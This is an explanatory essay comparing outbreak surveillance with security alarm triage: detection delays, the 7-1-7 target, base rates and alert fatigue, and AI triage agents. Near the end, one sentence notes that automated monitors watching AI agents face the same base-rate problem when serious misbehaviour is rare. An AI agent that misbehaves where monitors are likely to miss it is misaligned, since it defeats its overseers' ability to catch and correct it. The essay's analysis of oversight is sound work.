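# Detection and response networks for threats that never end, and what an AI incident regime could copy from them

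## Why some threats need permanent watch

A detection and response network is a group of institutions that watch for a recurring danger, check the reports they receive and organise help when a report proves true. Public health agencies run such networks for infectious disease, and computer security teams run them for software flaws and break-ins. They are standing systems, meaning that they have no planned end date. The World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations, runs one of the oldest. Its outbreak bulletin, the *Weekly Epidemiological Record* (2026), dates from 1926, when the League of Nations first issued it.

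### Why new threats keep appearing

Vaccination campaigns had eradicated smallpox by 1980, but smallpox infected only humans and so could not survive in an animal population. Many other pathogens can. Biologists call the passage of a pathogen from an animal into a human *spillover*, and Li and Tay (2026), in *Why emerging infectious diseases are becoming more complex in the twenty-first century*, break it into stages. The pathogen must persist in an animal population, leave the animal in infectious form, reach a person and infect human cells. To cause an epidemic, it must then also pass from person to person. Most exposures fail at one of these stages, but new ones follow for as long as the animals carry the pathogen and people live near them.

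The coronavirus that causes MERS, a severe lung disease, circulates in dromedary camels and repeatedly spills over into people, mostly without spreading far outside hospitals. SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, no longer depended on animals once it could spread between people, and it kept evolving. Its Omicron variant infected many people who had been vaccinated or previously infected. Yuksel and Mideo (2026), in *Host jumps need not be common just because spillover is*, point out that every spillover carries some chance of a pandemic, and that the available data are often too limited or biased to show which pathogens are the most dangerous. Monitoring only a fixed list of diseases could therefore miss the next pandemic.

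Researchers disagree about whether new diseases are becoming more frequent. Li and Tay list forces that push the rate up, including urban growth, travel, intensive farming, wildlife trade and climate change. According to *Pathogens and planetary change*, recorded spillovers of the most serious diseases rose steeply during the twentieth century, though better detection may explain part of the rise. The evidence is ambiguous. *Emergence of epidemic diseases* recounts how two groups of scientists cited the same 2008 dataset for opposite claims, with one group writing of two new viruses a year for a century and the other of an unprecedented rate. Even if the rate is not rising, a steady two new viruses a year would be enough to justify a permanent watch.

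Software flaws, by contrast, usually arise by mistake when programmers write or change code, though occasionally someone plants one on purpose. A flaw is called a *vulnerability* if it lets an attacker do something the program's makers did not intend, such as reading other users' files. When the makers learn of a vulnerability, they usually issue a patch, a corrected version of the code. A patch fixes one vulnerability in one program, and only on the machines whose owners install it. It can also help attackers, who compare the old code with the new to find the vulnerability. Google's security researchers think attackers may now be automating this comparison with AI, as Greig (2026) reported for the news site The Record.

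More than twice as many new security flaws became public in 2026 as in all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries by 13 November in CVE, the shared list that gives each publicly known flaw one identifier (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 entries the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people who search code with AI tools.

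As with viruses, such a count reflects both better detection and real change. Search tools find flaws that already existed, and the programme behind the list has also allowed more organisations to issue identifiers, according to Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks vulnerabilities. Attacks have grown more slowly than discoveries. The Google researchers counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

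### The six steps from emergence to learning

In both fields, a standing system's work follows the same order: emergence, signal, verification, notification, response, learning. WHO's *Early detection, assessment and response to acute public health events* (2014), a guide for national health authorities, defines most of these terms for public health. Two cases show what they mean in practice. One is the outbreak of Bundibugyo virus disease, a form of Ebola, declared by the Democratic Republic of the Congo in May 2026. The other is the xz backdoor of March 2024, a hidden entrance an attacker planted in xz, a free compression tool many Linux computers use.

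*Emergence* is the moment the threat comes into being, usually before anyone knows. Investigators can only estimate that moment in the Congolese case. A comparison of 139 virus genomes, cited by WHO, suggests that the virus was circulating by early to mid-March, several weeks before the first suspected patient now on record fell ill on 24 April. The xz backdoor emerged when the attacker slipped malicious code into the release files of version 5.6.0.

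A *signal* is unchecked information that may indicate a threat. WHO (2026) reports that on 5 May it received word of an unknown illness with high mortality in Mongbwalu, a gold-mining area in Ituri province, where four health workers had died within four days. The signal in the computing case looked far less alarming. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) describes noticing that logins through ssh, the standard tool for controlling a distant computer, were using a lot of processor time on a development version of the Debian operating system.

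*Verification* establishes whether a signal is a real event. The WHO guide describes going back to the original source, asking other sources or sending investigators to rule out hoaxes and false rumours. Most signals drop out. In one week of August 2026, WHO's staff screened about 627,661 raw signals, selected 20 for closer assessment and verified two new events.

Verification can also wrongly dismiss a real event. The provincial laboratory in Ituri ran a standard Ebola test on 20 samples and found nothing, because the test detects a different species of the virus. The national laboratory in Kinshasa then used broader tests and confirmed the outbreak on 15 May. Freund, too, was wrong at first, thinking the problem was in Debian's own copy of xz. Further investigation showed that the original project's release files contained the backdoor.

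*Notification* means formally telling the responsible authority about an event. For disease, the International Health Regulations (IHR), which are binding rules on cross-border health risks, require a government to notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that may be an international emergency. The Congolese health ministry declared the outbreak on the day of the laboratory result. A day later, the head of WHO declared a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), the formal alarm under the IHR. Software has no single such authority. Freund published the findings on 29 March 2024 on a public mailing list where open-source maintainers discuss security problems.

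*Response* covers everything people then do to limit the harm. By 15 May health workers in Ituri had isolated 24 suspected patients and listed 65 of their contacts. Insecurity kept the workers from following up many of the contacts, and several died before anyone could isolate them. The response to xz began on the mailing list. One reader asked whether going back to a release older than 5.6.0 was enough. Liguori (2024), replying less than 40 minutes after Freund's message, warned that the attacker could have tampered with the older files too.

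*Learning* means changing things after an event so that the next one does less damage. In August WHO drew two lessons from the Congolese outbreak while it was still growing: a negative test for one Ebola species should lead quickly to tests for the others, and investigators should treat clusters of unexplained deaths and sick health workers as early signals. The xz backdoor attacked OpenSSH, a widely used login program. Debian and some other Linux distributions had modified OpenSSH to send status notices to the operating system through an outside library, and the malicious code arrived through that library. The OpenSSH developers then added their own code to send these notices without the library, a change that Solar Designer (2024) reported on the same mailing list within three weeks of Freund's message.

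Three more terms need defining because the two fields use them differently. Under the IHR, an *event* is either a case of disease or an occurrence that could lead to disease, so contaminated water counts before anyone has drunk it. In computing, an *incident* is an event that breaches a system's security or the rules for its use, so a vulnerability that nobody has exploited is not an incident. A *near miss* is an event that caused no incident but could easily have done so. The xz backdoor was a near miss for most of the world's servers because Freund caught it before it reached the stable versions of Linux that they run.

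WHO uses the word *alert* less consistently. The WHO guide reserves it for an event that staff have verified, assessed and found to need action, but WHO's outbreak notices also use it for the first unverified report, such as the one of 5 May.

### How a standing system differs from an emergency effort

An emergency effort starts and ends with one event. On 5 June 2026, three weeks after the Congolese declaration, WHO and the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention asked for US$518 million to help African countries prepare for and fight the outbreak, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus, Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026). A standing system has to be running before the first patient falls ill. Its managers can never declare the threat over, so they have to judge the system mainly by how long each event goes unnoticed and how much it costs.

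WHO has compared delays across the three known outbreaks of Bundibugyo virus. In Uganda in 2007, laboratory confirmation came 119 days after the first alert, partly because the virus was new to science. Confirmation took 14 days in the Congolese outbreak of 2012 and 10 days in 2026. But the time before the first alert did not shorten. Clinics and local health offices still took weeks to notice something unusual, and the virus spread unrecognised for at least 35 days in 2012 and, if the genome estimate is right, for seven weeks or more in 2026.

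Loss per event varies even more. The country's previous Ebola outbreak, in 2025, ended after 64 cases and 45 deaths. By 2 December 2026 the Bundibugyo outbreak had reached 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Slow detection explains only part of the difference. Armed conflict also restricts the response teams in Ituri, miners and traders move constantly through the region, and there is no licensed vaccine against this species. The same delay leads to far greater losses in such a place than in a remote rural district, which is one reason to measure delay and loss separately.

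Staffing and funding also have to last through quiet years. Anthony Fauci, who directed the United States institute for infectious disease research for decades, wrote in 2012 that these diseases are a perpetual challenge and that "our response must be perpetual as well". *Improving the Infectious Diseases Physician Scientist Workforce* quotes that line and warns that physician scientists in the field are ageing and too few younger ones are replacing them. Interest tends to follow crises. NIH's *Dr. Fauci reflects on the perpetual challenge of infectious diseases* (2022) summarises a later essay in which Fauci recalled that the field had once seemed potentially static and that the arrival of HIV/AIDS in 1981 drew many more people into it. Recruits need years of training, so a system that hires only in response to crises will be short of experts when the next one comes.

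Meanwhile, the threat changes and the institution becomes outdated. The international sanitary rules of 1951 covered six diseases: cholera, plague, yellow fever, smallpox, relapsing fever and typhus. Governments shortened the list, and after the 1981 amendments only cholera, plague and yellow fever remained, according to *IHR amendments and the “pandemic agreement” an Israeli perspective*. HIV/AIDS, which was not on the list, was first reported that same year. Hardiman (2012) writes in *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations* that by the 1990s the rules no longer suited the way health risks crossed borders. WHO's member states asked for a revision in 1995 and adopted one in 2005.

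### A short chronology

The first of these institutions took a long time to build. *Adrien Proust*, an article on a French physician who attended several of the early sanitary conferences, describes how Britain and Austria argued in 1851 that quarantine was useless against cholera, and how the meetings up to 1874 achieved little of substance. Governments held 14 such conferences in all, by the count in *An Awkward Fit*, and a permanent international health office followed in 1907. The main dates since the first conference are these:

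- 1851: Delegates from eleven countries meet in Paris for the first International Sanitary Conference.
- 1951: WHO's member states adopt the International Sanitary Regulations, which they rename the International Health Regulations in 1969.
- 1988: After a self-spreading program, the Morris worm, disrupts much of the early internet, the United States government funds the first computer emergency response team (CERT), at Carnegie Mellon University.
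- 1997: WHO sets up a permanent mechanism to detect and verify outbreaks, described in WHO's *2019 Report on acute public health events* (2020).
- 1999: MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, launches the CVE list.
- 2000: WHO and its partners found the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN), a pool of institutions that send experts to outbreaks.
- 2005: WHO's member states adopt the revised IHR, which apply to health risks of any origin and take effect in 2007.

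Artificial intelligence may now need a similar watch, since developers keep releasing new systems and people keep finding new uses for them, some harmful. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or breaches limits set for it, or is used to do either. The question is which features of the health and computer security systems a regime for detecting and responding to AI incidents would need to copy, and which would not carry over.

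## Collecting early signals of an outbreak and timing the delay

Health agencies look for outbreaks in two main ways. In *indicator-based surveillance*, clinics and laboratories report the cases they diagnose, and analysts compare the total with the number they normally expect. In *event-based surveillance*, analysts search news stories, rumours and doctors' messages for anything unusual. Genetic sequencing and wastewater testing add evidence that case counts and news reports cannot provide.

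### Counting cases, scanning reports and testing samples

A common rule for detecting outbreaks is to raise an alarm when the number of cases exceeds the average by more than two standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how much the count normally varies. Suppose a district recorded 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 measles cases in the same week of the past five years. The average is 5 and the standard deviation is about 1.6, so the threshold is 5 + (2 × 1.6), or 8.2, and nine cases in that week this year would raise an alarm. A lower threshold would catch outbreaks sooner but cause more false alarms.

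Counting cases works best for familiar diseases. It can reveal a rise across a district even when each doctor has seen only one or two patients. But a new disease has no reporting category and no past average for comparison. Counts also miss people who never reach a clinic, and they lag behind the spread of infection because people fall ill, seek care and wait for test results before anyone counts them. According to the expert review *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, 2021), COVID-19 was already spreading widely in many countries when hospitals began to fill.

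Most of the work of counting cases is routine. Clinics have to file reports and laboratories have to run tests in quiet weeks as well as busy ones. Researchers have measured the resulting delays mostly in richer countries. Of the 48 studies reviewed in *Timeliness of notification systems for infectious diseases*, 20 came from the United States and 14 from Europe.

Event-based surveillance can pick up a cluster of unexplained illness on the day someone writes about it, before any diagnosis. One of its best-known channels is ProMED, an International Society for Infectious Diseases email list where expert moderators post reports and comment on them. WHO's tool, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), gathers online reports for analysts to sort, as Canada's older GPHIN system does. A version launched in October 2025 can also transcribe and translate radio broadcasts, according to WHO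 (2025). By WHO's count, more than 110 countries and about 30 organisations use EIOS.

Scanning works poorly where few people report on local events, or where they fear punishment for doing so. It can also miss a slow rise in cases that no single doctor finds remarkable. WHO offers EIOS to governments for free, but they still have to pay analysts to read what it collects. The sources need money too, and in 2025 the EIOS team told users that new ProMED posts no longer reached the system because ProMED had begun charging for subscriptions.

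Sequencing reads the genetic material in a sample and can identify a pathogen that nobody was looking for, unlike the standard test that missed the Bundibugyo virus in Ituri. One patient's sample may be enough, but the result doesn't show how many other people are ill. Sequencing also needs expensive machines and trained staff, so many hospitals send their samples elsewhere and wait for the results.

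Wastewater testing detects genetic material that infected people shed into the sewers, including people who feel well. The Independent Panel cites estimates that this group makes up, on average, 17% to 20% of people infected with the COVID-19 virus. One sample can cover a whole neighbourhood, which keeps the cost per person low, but laboratories have to repeat the test regularly to detect a change. The method cannot identify who is infected, it misses homes without sewers, and most tests detect only pathogens chosen in advance.

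### How word of the Wuhan pneumonia reached WHO

Sequencing produced one of the earliest signals of COVID-19. On 24 December 2019, doctors at Wuhan Central Hospital sent lung fluid from a 65-year-old patient to Vision Medicals, a genomics company in another city. Three days later the company telephoned to say the sample contained a new coronavirus, according to the Congressional Research Service chronology *COVID-19 and China*. The same day, Zhang Jixian, a doctor at a different Wuhan hospital, reported three members of one family with unexplained pneumonia, reasoning that they must have caught something infectious. Her hospital informed its district's disease control centre.

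The companies and the doctors each had only part of the information. A source at BGI Genomics, which had sequenced the virus from a patient at another hospital, later told the Chinese news organisation Caixin that the company did not know several people were ill with it. Zhang had seen the cluster but did not know the cause.

The news became public over the next few days. The times below are Chinese, seven hours ahead of Geneva, and come mainly from the Congressional Research Service:

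- 30 December, 3:10 p.m.: The Wuhan Municipal Health Commission, the city's health authority, sends hospitals an urgent notice asking for their recent cases of unexplained pneumonia. Someone leaks it online within 12 minutes.
- About 4 p.m.: Ai Fen, head of emergency medicine at Wuhan Central Hospital, reads a laboratory report that wrongly identifies a patient's infection as SARS, the disease behind the 2003 epidemic. Ai circles the result in red and shares a picture of it with colleagues.
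- 5:43 p.m.: Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at the same hospital, forwards the picture to former classmates.
- 6:50 p.m.: The commission sends a second notice, on how to manage these patients, and someone leaks that within 10 minutes.
- Late evening: Gao Fu, head of China's national disease control agency, learns of the outbreak from social media, according to Oxford University Press' *A chronology of the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan, China* (2024), which draws on a book by Dali Yang.
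- 31 December, about 10 a.m.: A regular contributor alerts Marjorie Pollack, an epidemiologist at ProMED, to a message about the notice on the social network Weibo, as the news site Pieuvre reports.
- 10:16 a.m.: The business news outlet Yicai publishes a story, having confirmed the notices through the commission's public hotline.
- 12:59 p.m., or 5:59 a.m. in Geneva: ProMED posts a machine translation of the story and asks readers for more information.
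- 1:38 p.m.: The commission issues its first public statement, reporting 27 cases, seven of them serious.

WHO learned of the outbreak that day by three routes, according to *COVID-19* (2021) by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response. EIOS picked up the ProMED post, WHO's office in China noticed the commission's statement, and Taiwan's disease control agency wrote to WHO after seeing reports online. Taiwan's Ministry of Health and Welfare (2019) reports that Taiwan also asked the Chinese agency directly and received an answer the same evening. WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January, according to its own timeline (WHO, 2020).

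All three routes relied on public information rather than a formal notification from the Chinese government. Human judgement also mattered. In ProMED's *Undiagnosed pneumonia* (2019), the moderator, who had handled reports during the SARS epidemic, compared the social media activity to the rumours of that time and asked whether laboratories had ruled out influenza, SARS and legionnaires' disease. Even the mistaken SARS result helped, because the picture of it alerted Chinese journalists that the notices might be important.

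Official case counting was slower, partly because of how the authorities defined a case. The definition that ProMED translated required, among other things, no improvement after three to five days of antibiotics. A later definition, recorded in Yang's timeline, covered only people exposed to a particular seafood market and their relatives, although some patients had no link to it. On 9 January, doctors at another Wuhan hospital entered two cases in the national reporting system, which confirmed the submission, but the cases then disappeared. Informal reports had worked, but Wuhan police threatened them on 1 January by announcing that they had punished eight people for spreading rumours about the disease.

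### Timing the delay with the 7-1-7 target

Before COVID-19, experts judged a country's readiness mainly by checking whether it had laboratories, plans and trained staff. The Independent Panel found that such rankings bore no relation to how well countries then contained the virus. The United States had the highest total score on one of them, the Global Health Security Index. Frieden and colleagues proposed a different measure in 2021, the 7-1-7 target, which times what happens in real outbreaks. The target uses three clocks, defined as follows by Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*:

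| Clock | Starts | Stops | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The threat emerges | Someone first records the event, in any system | 7 days |
| Notification | Someone first records the event | A public health authority responsible for acting receives a report | 1 day |
| Early response | The authority receives the report | Responders complete every early action that applies | 7 days |

Responders must take seven early actions: start an investigation, assess the risk, confirm the cause in a laboratory, begin treatment and infection control in clinics, begin countermeasures in the community, inform the public and set up a body to coordinate the work. Some of these, such as treatment, count as complete once they have started, so responders can meet the target while the outbreak is still growing.

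The date of emergence is the hardest to establish. For a disease that is always present in an area, it is the date cases rose above the baseline by a set amount, so it depends on the amount chosen and on counts that arrive late. For other diseases, it is the day symptoms began in the first known patient, or in the first one linked to the outbreak. Investigators have to trace cases backwards to find that day, and the date changes if they find an earlier patient.

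The Wuhan outbreak shows how much the choice matters. If Zhang's report on 27 December counts as detection, it came 19 days after 8 December, the first onset date that Chinese authorities gave WHO. It came 26 days after 1 December, the onset date in a *Lancet* article by doctors from Wuhan, and 40 days after 17 November, a date reported by the *South China Morning Post* and disputed by Gao. All three delays exceed the detection target. But the hospital told the district disease control centre on 27 December, so the outbreak would probably have met the notification target, even though WHO heard nothing for another four days.

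Bochner and colleagues tested the target on 41 events between 2018 and 2022 in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Government officials reconstructed the dates from records and listed what had slowed or helped them. The detection target was met in 22 events (54%), the notification target in 29 (71%) and the early response target in 20 (49%). Only 11 (27%) met all three. Half of the events took six days or less to detect, but the slowest took 157.

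Results varied widely by disease. Six of the 11 outbreaks of viral haemorrhagic fever, a group of severe diseases that includes Lassa fever, met the whole target. None of the ten outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases such as measles did, and their median early response took 31 days. Responders took their first action within a day in 80% of all events, so getting started was rarely the difficulty.

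The officials named 129 bottlenecks. The most common obstacle to detection was that health workers did not suspect or recognise the disease (12 of 41 detection bottlenecks). For notification, it was a failure to pass on the report (7 of 32), and for response, a lack of money or other resources to begin (9 of 56). In 162 answers about what helped, alert health workers came up 11 times and environmental surveillance, which includes wastewater testing, came up once. In these countries, training clinicians and giving them someone to call may do more for early detection than new laboratory methods.

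These figures are probably not typical of all outbreaks. Officials chose the events and assessed their own work, and three of the researchers had helped propose the target. When the date of an early action was missing, the researchers used the latest date they had, which could make a response look faster than it was. They had not yet tested whether meeting the target reduces illness or deaths.

WHO nevertheless included the 7-1-7 target in a work programme published in 2025, according to *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, a study of the target's use in Thailand in 2024 and 2025. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics* follows events in Liberia from January 2024 to June 2025. It compares them by county and six-month period, and compares mpox with other diseases. Such comparisons need a more complete record of events than the five-country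 sample provided.

### Which outbreaks enter the public record

The three clocks can time only outbreaks that someone eventually notices. In *The World Health Organization's Disease Outbreak News*, Carlson, Boyce and colleagues (2023) cite earlier research suggesting that surveillance systems missed or failed to report at least half of all past Ebola outbreaks. Their own study examines 2,789 public outbreak bulletins that WHO issued from January 1996 to December 2019. WHO chooses which events to publish and may issue many updates on one outbreak, so the number of bulletins is not a count of outbreaks.

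China had the most bulletins, with 262, followed by Saudi Arabia with 189 and the Democratic Republic of the Congo with 171. One disease often makes up most of a country's total. Influenza A accounted for 218 of China's bulletins and 112 of Egypt's 115, and MERS for 179 of Saudi Arabia's. Governments must report human infections with new types of influenza, which helps explain why influenza A had the most bulletins of any disease, with 776. Almost all the malaria bulletins are from 1998, although malaria causes illness every year.

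Egypt ranked fifth, but neighbouring Libya had no bulletins. Carlson and colleagues attribute the gap to the collapse of Libya's health system after two civil wars. A country may report few outbreaks because few people are looking for them, so better surveillance can make a country look less healthy.

The ranking also depends on what researchers count. *Reporting trends and seasonality in the World Health Organization's Disease Outbreak News*, which extends the period to 2023, counts bulletins and ranks China first with 269. *Global distribution and health impact of infectious disease outbreaks, 1996–2023* covers the same years but ranks the Democratic Republic of the Congo first, because it counts what it calls outbreak events.

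Only nine of the 242 bulletins WHO issued from 2020 to 2023 concerned COVID-19, according to *The WHO Disease Outbreak News during the Covid-19 pandemic* (Weets, Carlson and colleagues, 2024). WHO had moved most of its updates on the virus to separate situation reports. Only eight bulletins in those four years dealt specifically with China, three of them about influenza A. Weets and colleagues suggest that COVID-19 may have made other influenza-like illnesses harder to tell apart, in which case the drop in reports would reflect weaker detection rather than fewer infections.

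## Filtering alarms: false positives and tired analysts

Closer monitoring produces more alarms, and someone has to check which are real. The workload depends on how well the detector works and how rare the threat is. *Sensitivity* is the share of real threats that raise an alarm, and the *false positive rate* is the share of harmless events that raise one. A manufacturer can measure both in a test. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are real. The people answering the alarms notice precision, which also depends on how common the threat is where the detector runs.

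### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company's computers record a million events a day, of which 10 are malicious, and its detector has a sensitivity of 99% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. On average, the detector raises alarms for 9.9 of the malicious events and about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is therefore 9.9 ÷ 1,009.9, or about 1%.

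Bayes' rule gives the general formula. The *base rate* is the share of all events that are malicious, here 10 in a million:

precision = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ [(base rate × sensitivity) + ((1 − base rate) × false positive rate)]

Perfect sensitivity would hardly change precision, because false alarms far outnumber true ones. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would raise precision to about 9%.

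People who hear that a detector is 99% accurate tend to forget how rare the threat is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the idea to computer security. Axelsson imagined a small office whose computers produce 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. For two out of three alarms to be real, a detector that caught both intrusions could raise only one false alarm a day, a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the office would get about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of all alarms would be real. Several of the detectors whose test results Axelsson reviewed had false positive rates ten to a thousand times too high.

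A second test can greatly improve precision. Suppose the company runs its 1,010 alarms through another test, with a sensitivity of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%. About 9.8 real alarms and 10 false ones remain, so precision rises from 1% to about 50%. The company also misses a few more attacks, because each test lets some through.

This works only if the two tests make unrelated mistakes. If half of the false alarms come from nightly backups that look like data theft to both tests, about 505 false alarms remain and precision reaches only 2%. Repeating a test can also repeat a miss, as happened with the first Ebola tests in Ituri.

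Real alarm records look much like the worked example, or worse. Yang, Chen and colleagues studied 115 million network alerts from an American supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022 in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*. The centre's nine-person security team faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, although software handled some automatically from 2020. Only 0.01% of the alerts were linked to a successful attack, and at least 27% came from failed attacks. The centre lets researchers connect from around the world, so it probably attracts more suspicious traffic than a closed company network.

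Another 49% were what security staff call *benign triggers*: the detector correctly recognised the pattern it was looking for, but the activity had a legitimate reason. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) took the term from interviews with 21 practitioners at seven security operations centres, where analysts monitor an organisation's networks. One interviewee said that 99% of the alarms were false positives, but the paper concluded that most of these were benign triggers. A false alarm in the strict sense, with no security event behind it, points to a fault in the detector.

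One client of an interviewee's centre sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to delete data, so every sale set off an alarm. The analysts could not switch the rule off, because a real attack would contain the same words. A better detector would still have needed information about what the client sold to avoid these false alarms.

### Choosing a threshold

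Many detectors give each event a score, and their operators choose the score at which an alarm sounds. A lower threshold catches more real incidents but also raises more false alarms, which is the same trade-off as in counting cases of a disease. Engineers plot it as a curve, with the false positive rate along the bottom and sensitivity up the side. The curve runs from a threshold so high that the alarm never sounds to one so low that it sounds for every event. Changing the threshold only moves the detector along its curve, and raising the curve requires a better detector.

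In signal detection theory, which began with radar and radio, the best point on that curve depends on the costs of false alarms and misses. If checking an alarm costs $100 and catching an intrusion early saves $100,000, a check is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real intrusion is above 0.1%. Even a precision of 1% is then worthwhile, since the company in the example would spend $101,000 a day on checks and save about $990,000.

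The difficulty is finding enough people to review the alarms. At ten minutes per alarm, 1,010 alarms take 168 hours, which is a full day's work for 21 analysts. A company with three analysts has to raise the threshold, filter the alarms or leave most unread. The threshold that is best in theory may be far below the lowest one its staff can handle.

The people who pass on an alarm also may not be the ones who have to check it. Some centres watch networks for other organisations, and analysts there told Alahmadi and colleagues that they felt pressure to report anything suspicious, for fear of looking incompetent or incurring fines. Their clients then have to investigate.

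### What false alarms do to analysts

*Alert fatigue* is the decline in attention and accuracy among people who handle many alarms, most of them false. In 2000 Axelsson found no experiments on it in computer security, and relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships. These suggested that most operators would lose faith in an alarm system by the time half its alarms were false.

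Layman and colleagues (2023) tested that figure in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*. They recruited 52 people at an American university, many of them through computing mailing lists and security courses, and analysed the results of 51. Each participant played a junior analyst and judged alarms about accounts that had logged in from two distant cities within an impossibly short time. Of the 50 scored alarms, 25 were false for one group and 43 for the other. The higher rate, 86%, is closer to what real analysts see. Participants did not know which group they were in, and nobody told them whether their answers were right.

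| Result | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms passed on (median) | 83% | 86% |
| Precision of the alarms passed on (median) | 80% | 33% |
| Time to finish (median) | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |
| Correct decisions overall (mean) | 75% | 76% |

The large differences were in precision and time. Sensitivity did not differ significantly, nor did the participants' own ratings of their workload and frustration.

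Most of the fall in precision follows from the larger share of false alarms. The group with fewer false alarms passed on, on average, 78% of the real alarms and about 20% of the false ones. Someone equally skilled who faced seven real alarms and 43 false ones would have a precision of about 39%, close to the other group's mean of 42%. So the experiment does not show that false alarms made people worse at judging, though the group with more of them took longer over each alarm and sent senior colleagues a much less useful set.

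The sessions lasted about an hour, too short to reproduce months of night shifts. Rarer threats may also have a stronger effect. Layman and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which people did become worse at spotting malicious emails, but only when 99% of the emails were harmless. They also cite experiments in which people who were told how often an alarm system is right tended to act on its alarms about that often. If only 1% of alarms were real, analysts who did this would ignore about 99% of them, which would be disastrous.

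Analysts can usually tell a real alarm from a false one but often cannot say why. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, gave 12 analysts at a European centre six cases from its own records and 30 minutes to judge them. Of the 72 decisions, 60 were right (83%), but only 22 came with a correct explanation. Three analysts dismissed a computer's contact with an attacker's control server as a false alarm. Many said they lacked information, although nearly all of it was in the logs or the centre's list of equipment. The results come from one centre and six cases, but unexplained verdicts are a problem anywhere because colleagues cannot easily check them or use them to improve the alarm rules.

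### Handing the alarms to AI

Many centres now use AI for *triage*, the first sorting of alarms into those to close and those to investigate. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports Microsoft's trial of its own AI agent with 167 professional analysts, who judged emails that employees had reported as suspicious. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. About four-fifths of the gain came from skipping the emails that the agent had cleared. The 6.5 figure assumes that the agent makes no mistakes, and under more pessimistic assumptions the gain was about threefold.

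Bono also planted wrong verdicts to see whether analysts would notice. Analysts who saw that the agent had cleared a malicious email missed it 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts without the agent. Bono concludes that people add little by reviewing cleared emails and might as well skip them. The result also means that a person who has seen the AI's answer is no longer an independent second check. Analysts who judge a sample of emails without seeing the verdict would catch more of the AI's mistakes.

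Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 security practitioners at 17 organisations. Over-reliance on AI received the highest risk rating in almost every interview. One security chief said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." Most interviewees wanted AI tools to err on the side of false alarms and leave the final check to people. Many planned to adopt the tools anyway because of competitive pressure.

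AI triage can miss many attacks when nobody designs it to avoid this. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, gave 1,247 alerts to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, and let it search the surrounding records. They tried five ways of organising its work. The best dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst 70.2%. The model often treated an empty search result as evidence that nothing was wrong. Asking it to review its own work made the results worse. In one set-up, the review corrected 16 decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong.

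The researchers then split the work between several copies of the model. One investigated and proposed a verdict, another challenged it without seeing the first's private reasoning, and a third judged the dispute and required stronger evidence before closing an alert. The share of attack alerts dismissed fell to 3.1%. Analysts had to review 18.4% of all alerts, slightly more than the 18% that came from attacks.

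That result still depends on the base rate. The improved system wrongly passed on about 1.2% of the harmless alerts. At the supercomputing centre, 0.01% of alerts were linked to a successful attack. If the system's error rates stayed the same there, fewer than 1 in 100 of the alerts it passed on would be linked to one. Companies that use automated monitors on their AI agents have the same problem whenever serious misbehaviour is rare.

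### Target, swine flu and BioWatch

In 2013 the American retailer Target ignored a real alarm. It had installed a $1.6 million malware detector from the security firm FireEye a few months earlier. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, the detector found the attackers' software and Target's security centre in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where staff took no action. Target had switched off a function that would have deleted the malware automatically. Many security centres switch off automatic responses because responding to a false alarm can interrupt business.

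Target's alerts came on 30 November and 2 December, before the attackers began sending card data out of the network, according to an account quoted in Schneier (2014), *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach*. Its investigators found the alerts in the logs only after the Department of Justice told the company about the breach in mid-December. By then the attackers had taken information on as many as 110 million customers, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014).

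Alert fatigue is a likely but unproven cause. The AI Incident Database's *FireEye* page says the alerts reportedly arrived among many others that could have been false. Alahmadi and colleagues say only that the staff might have been sceptical.

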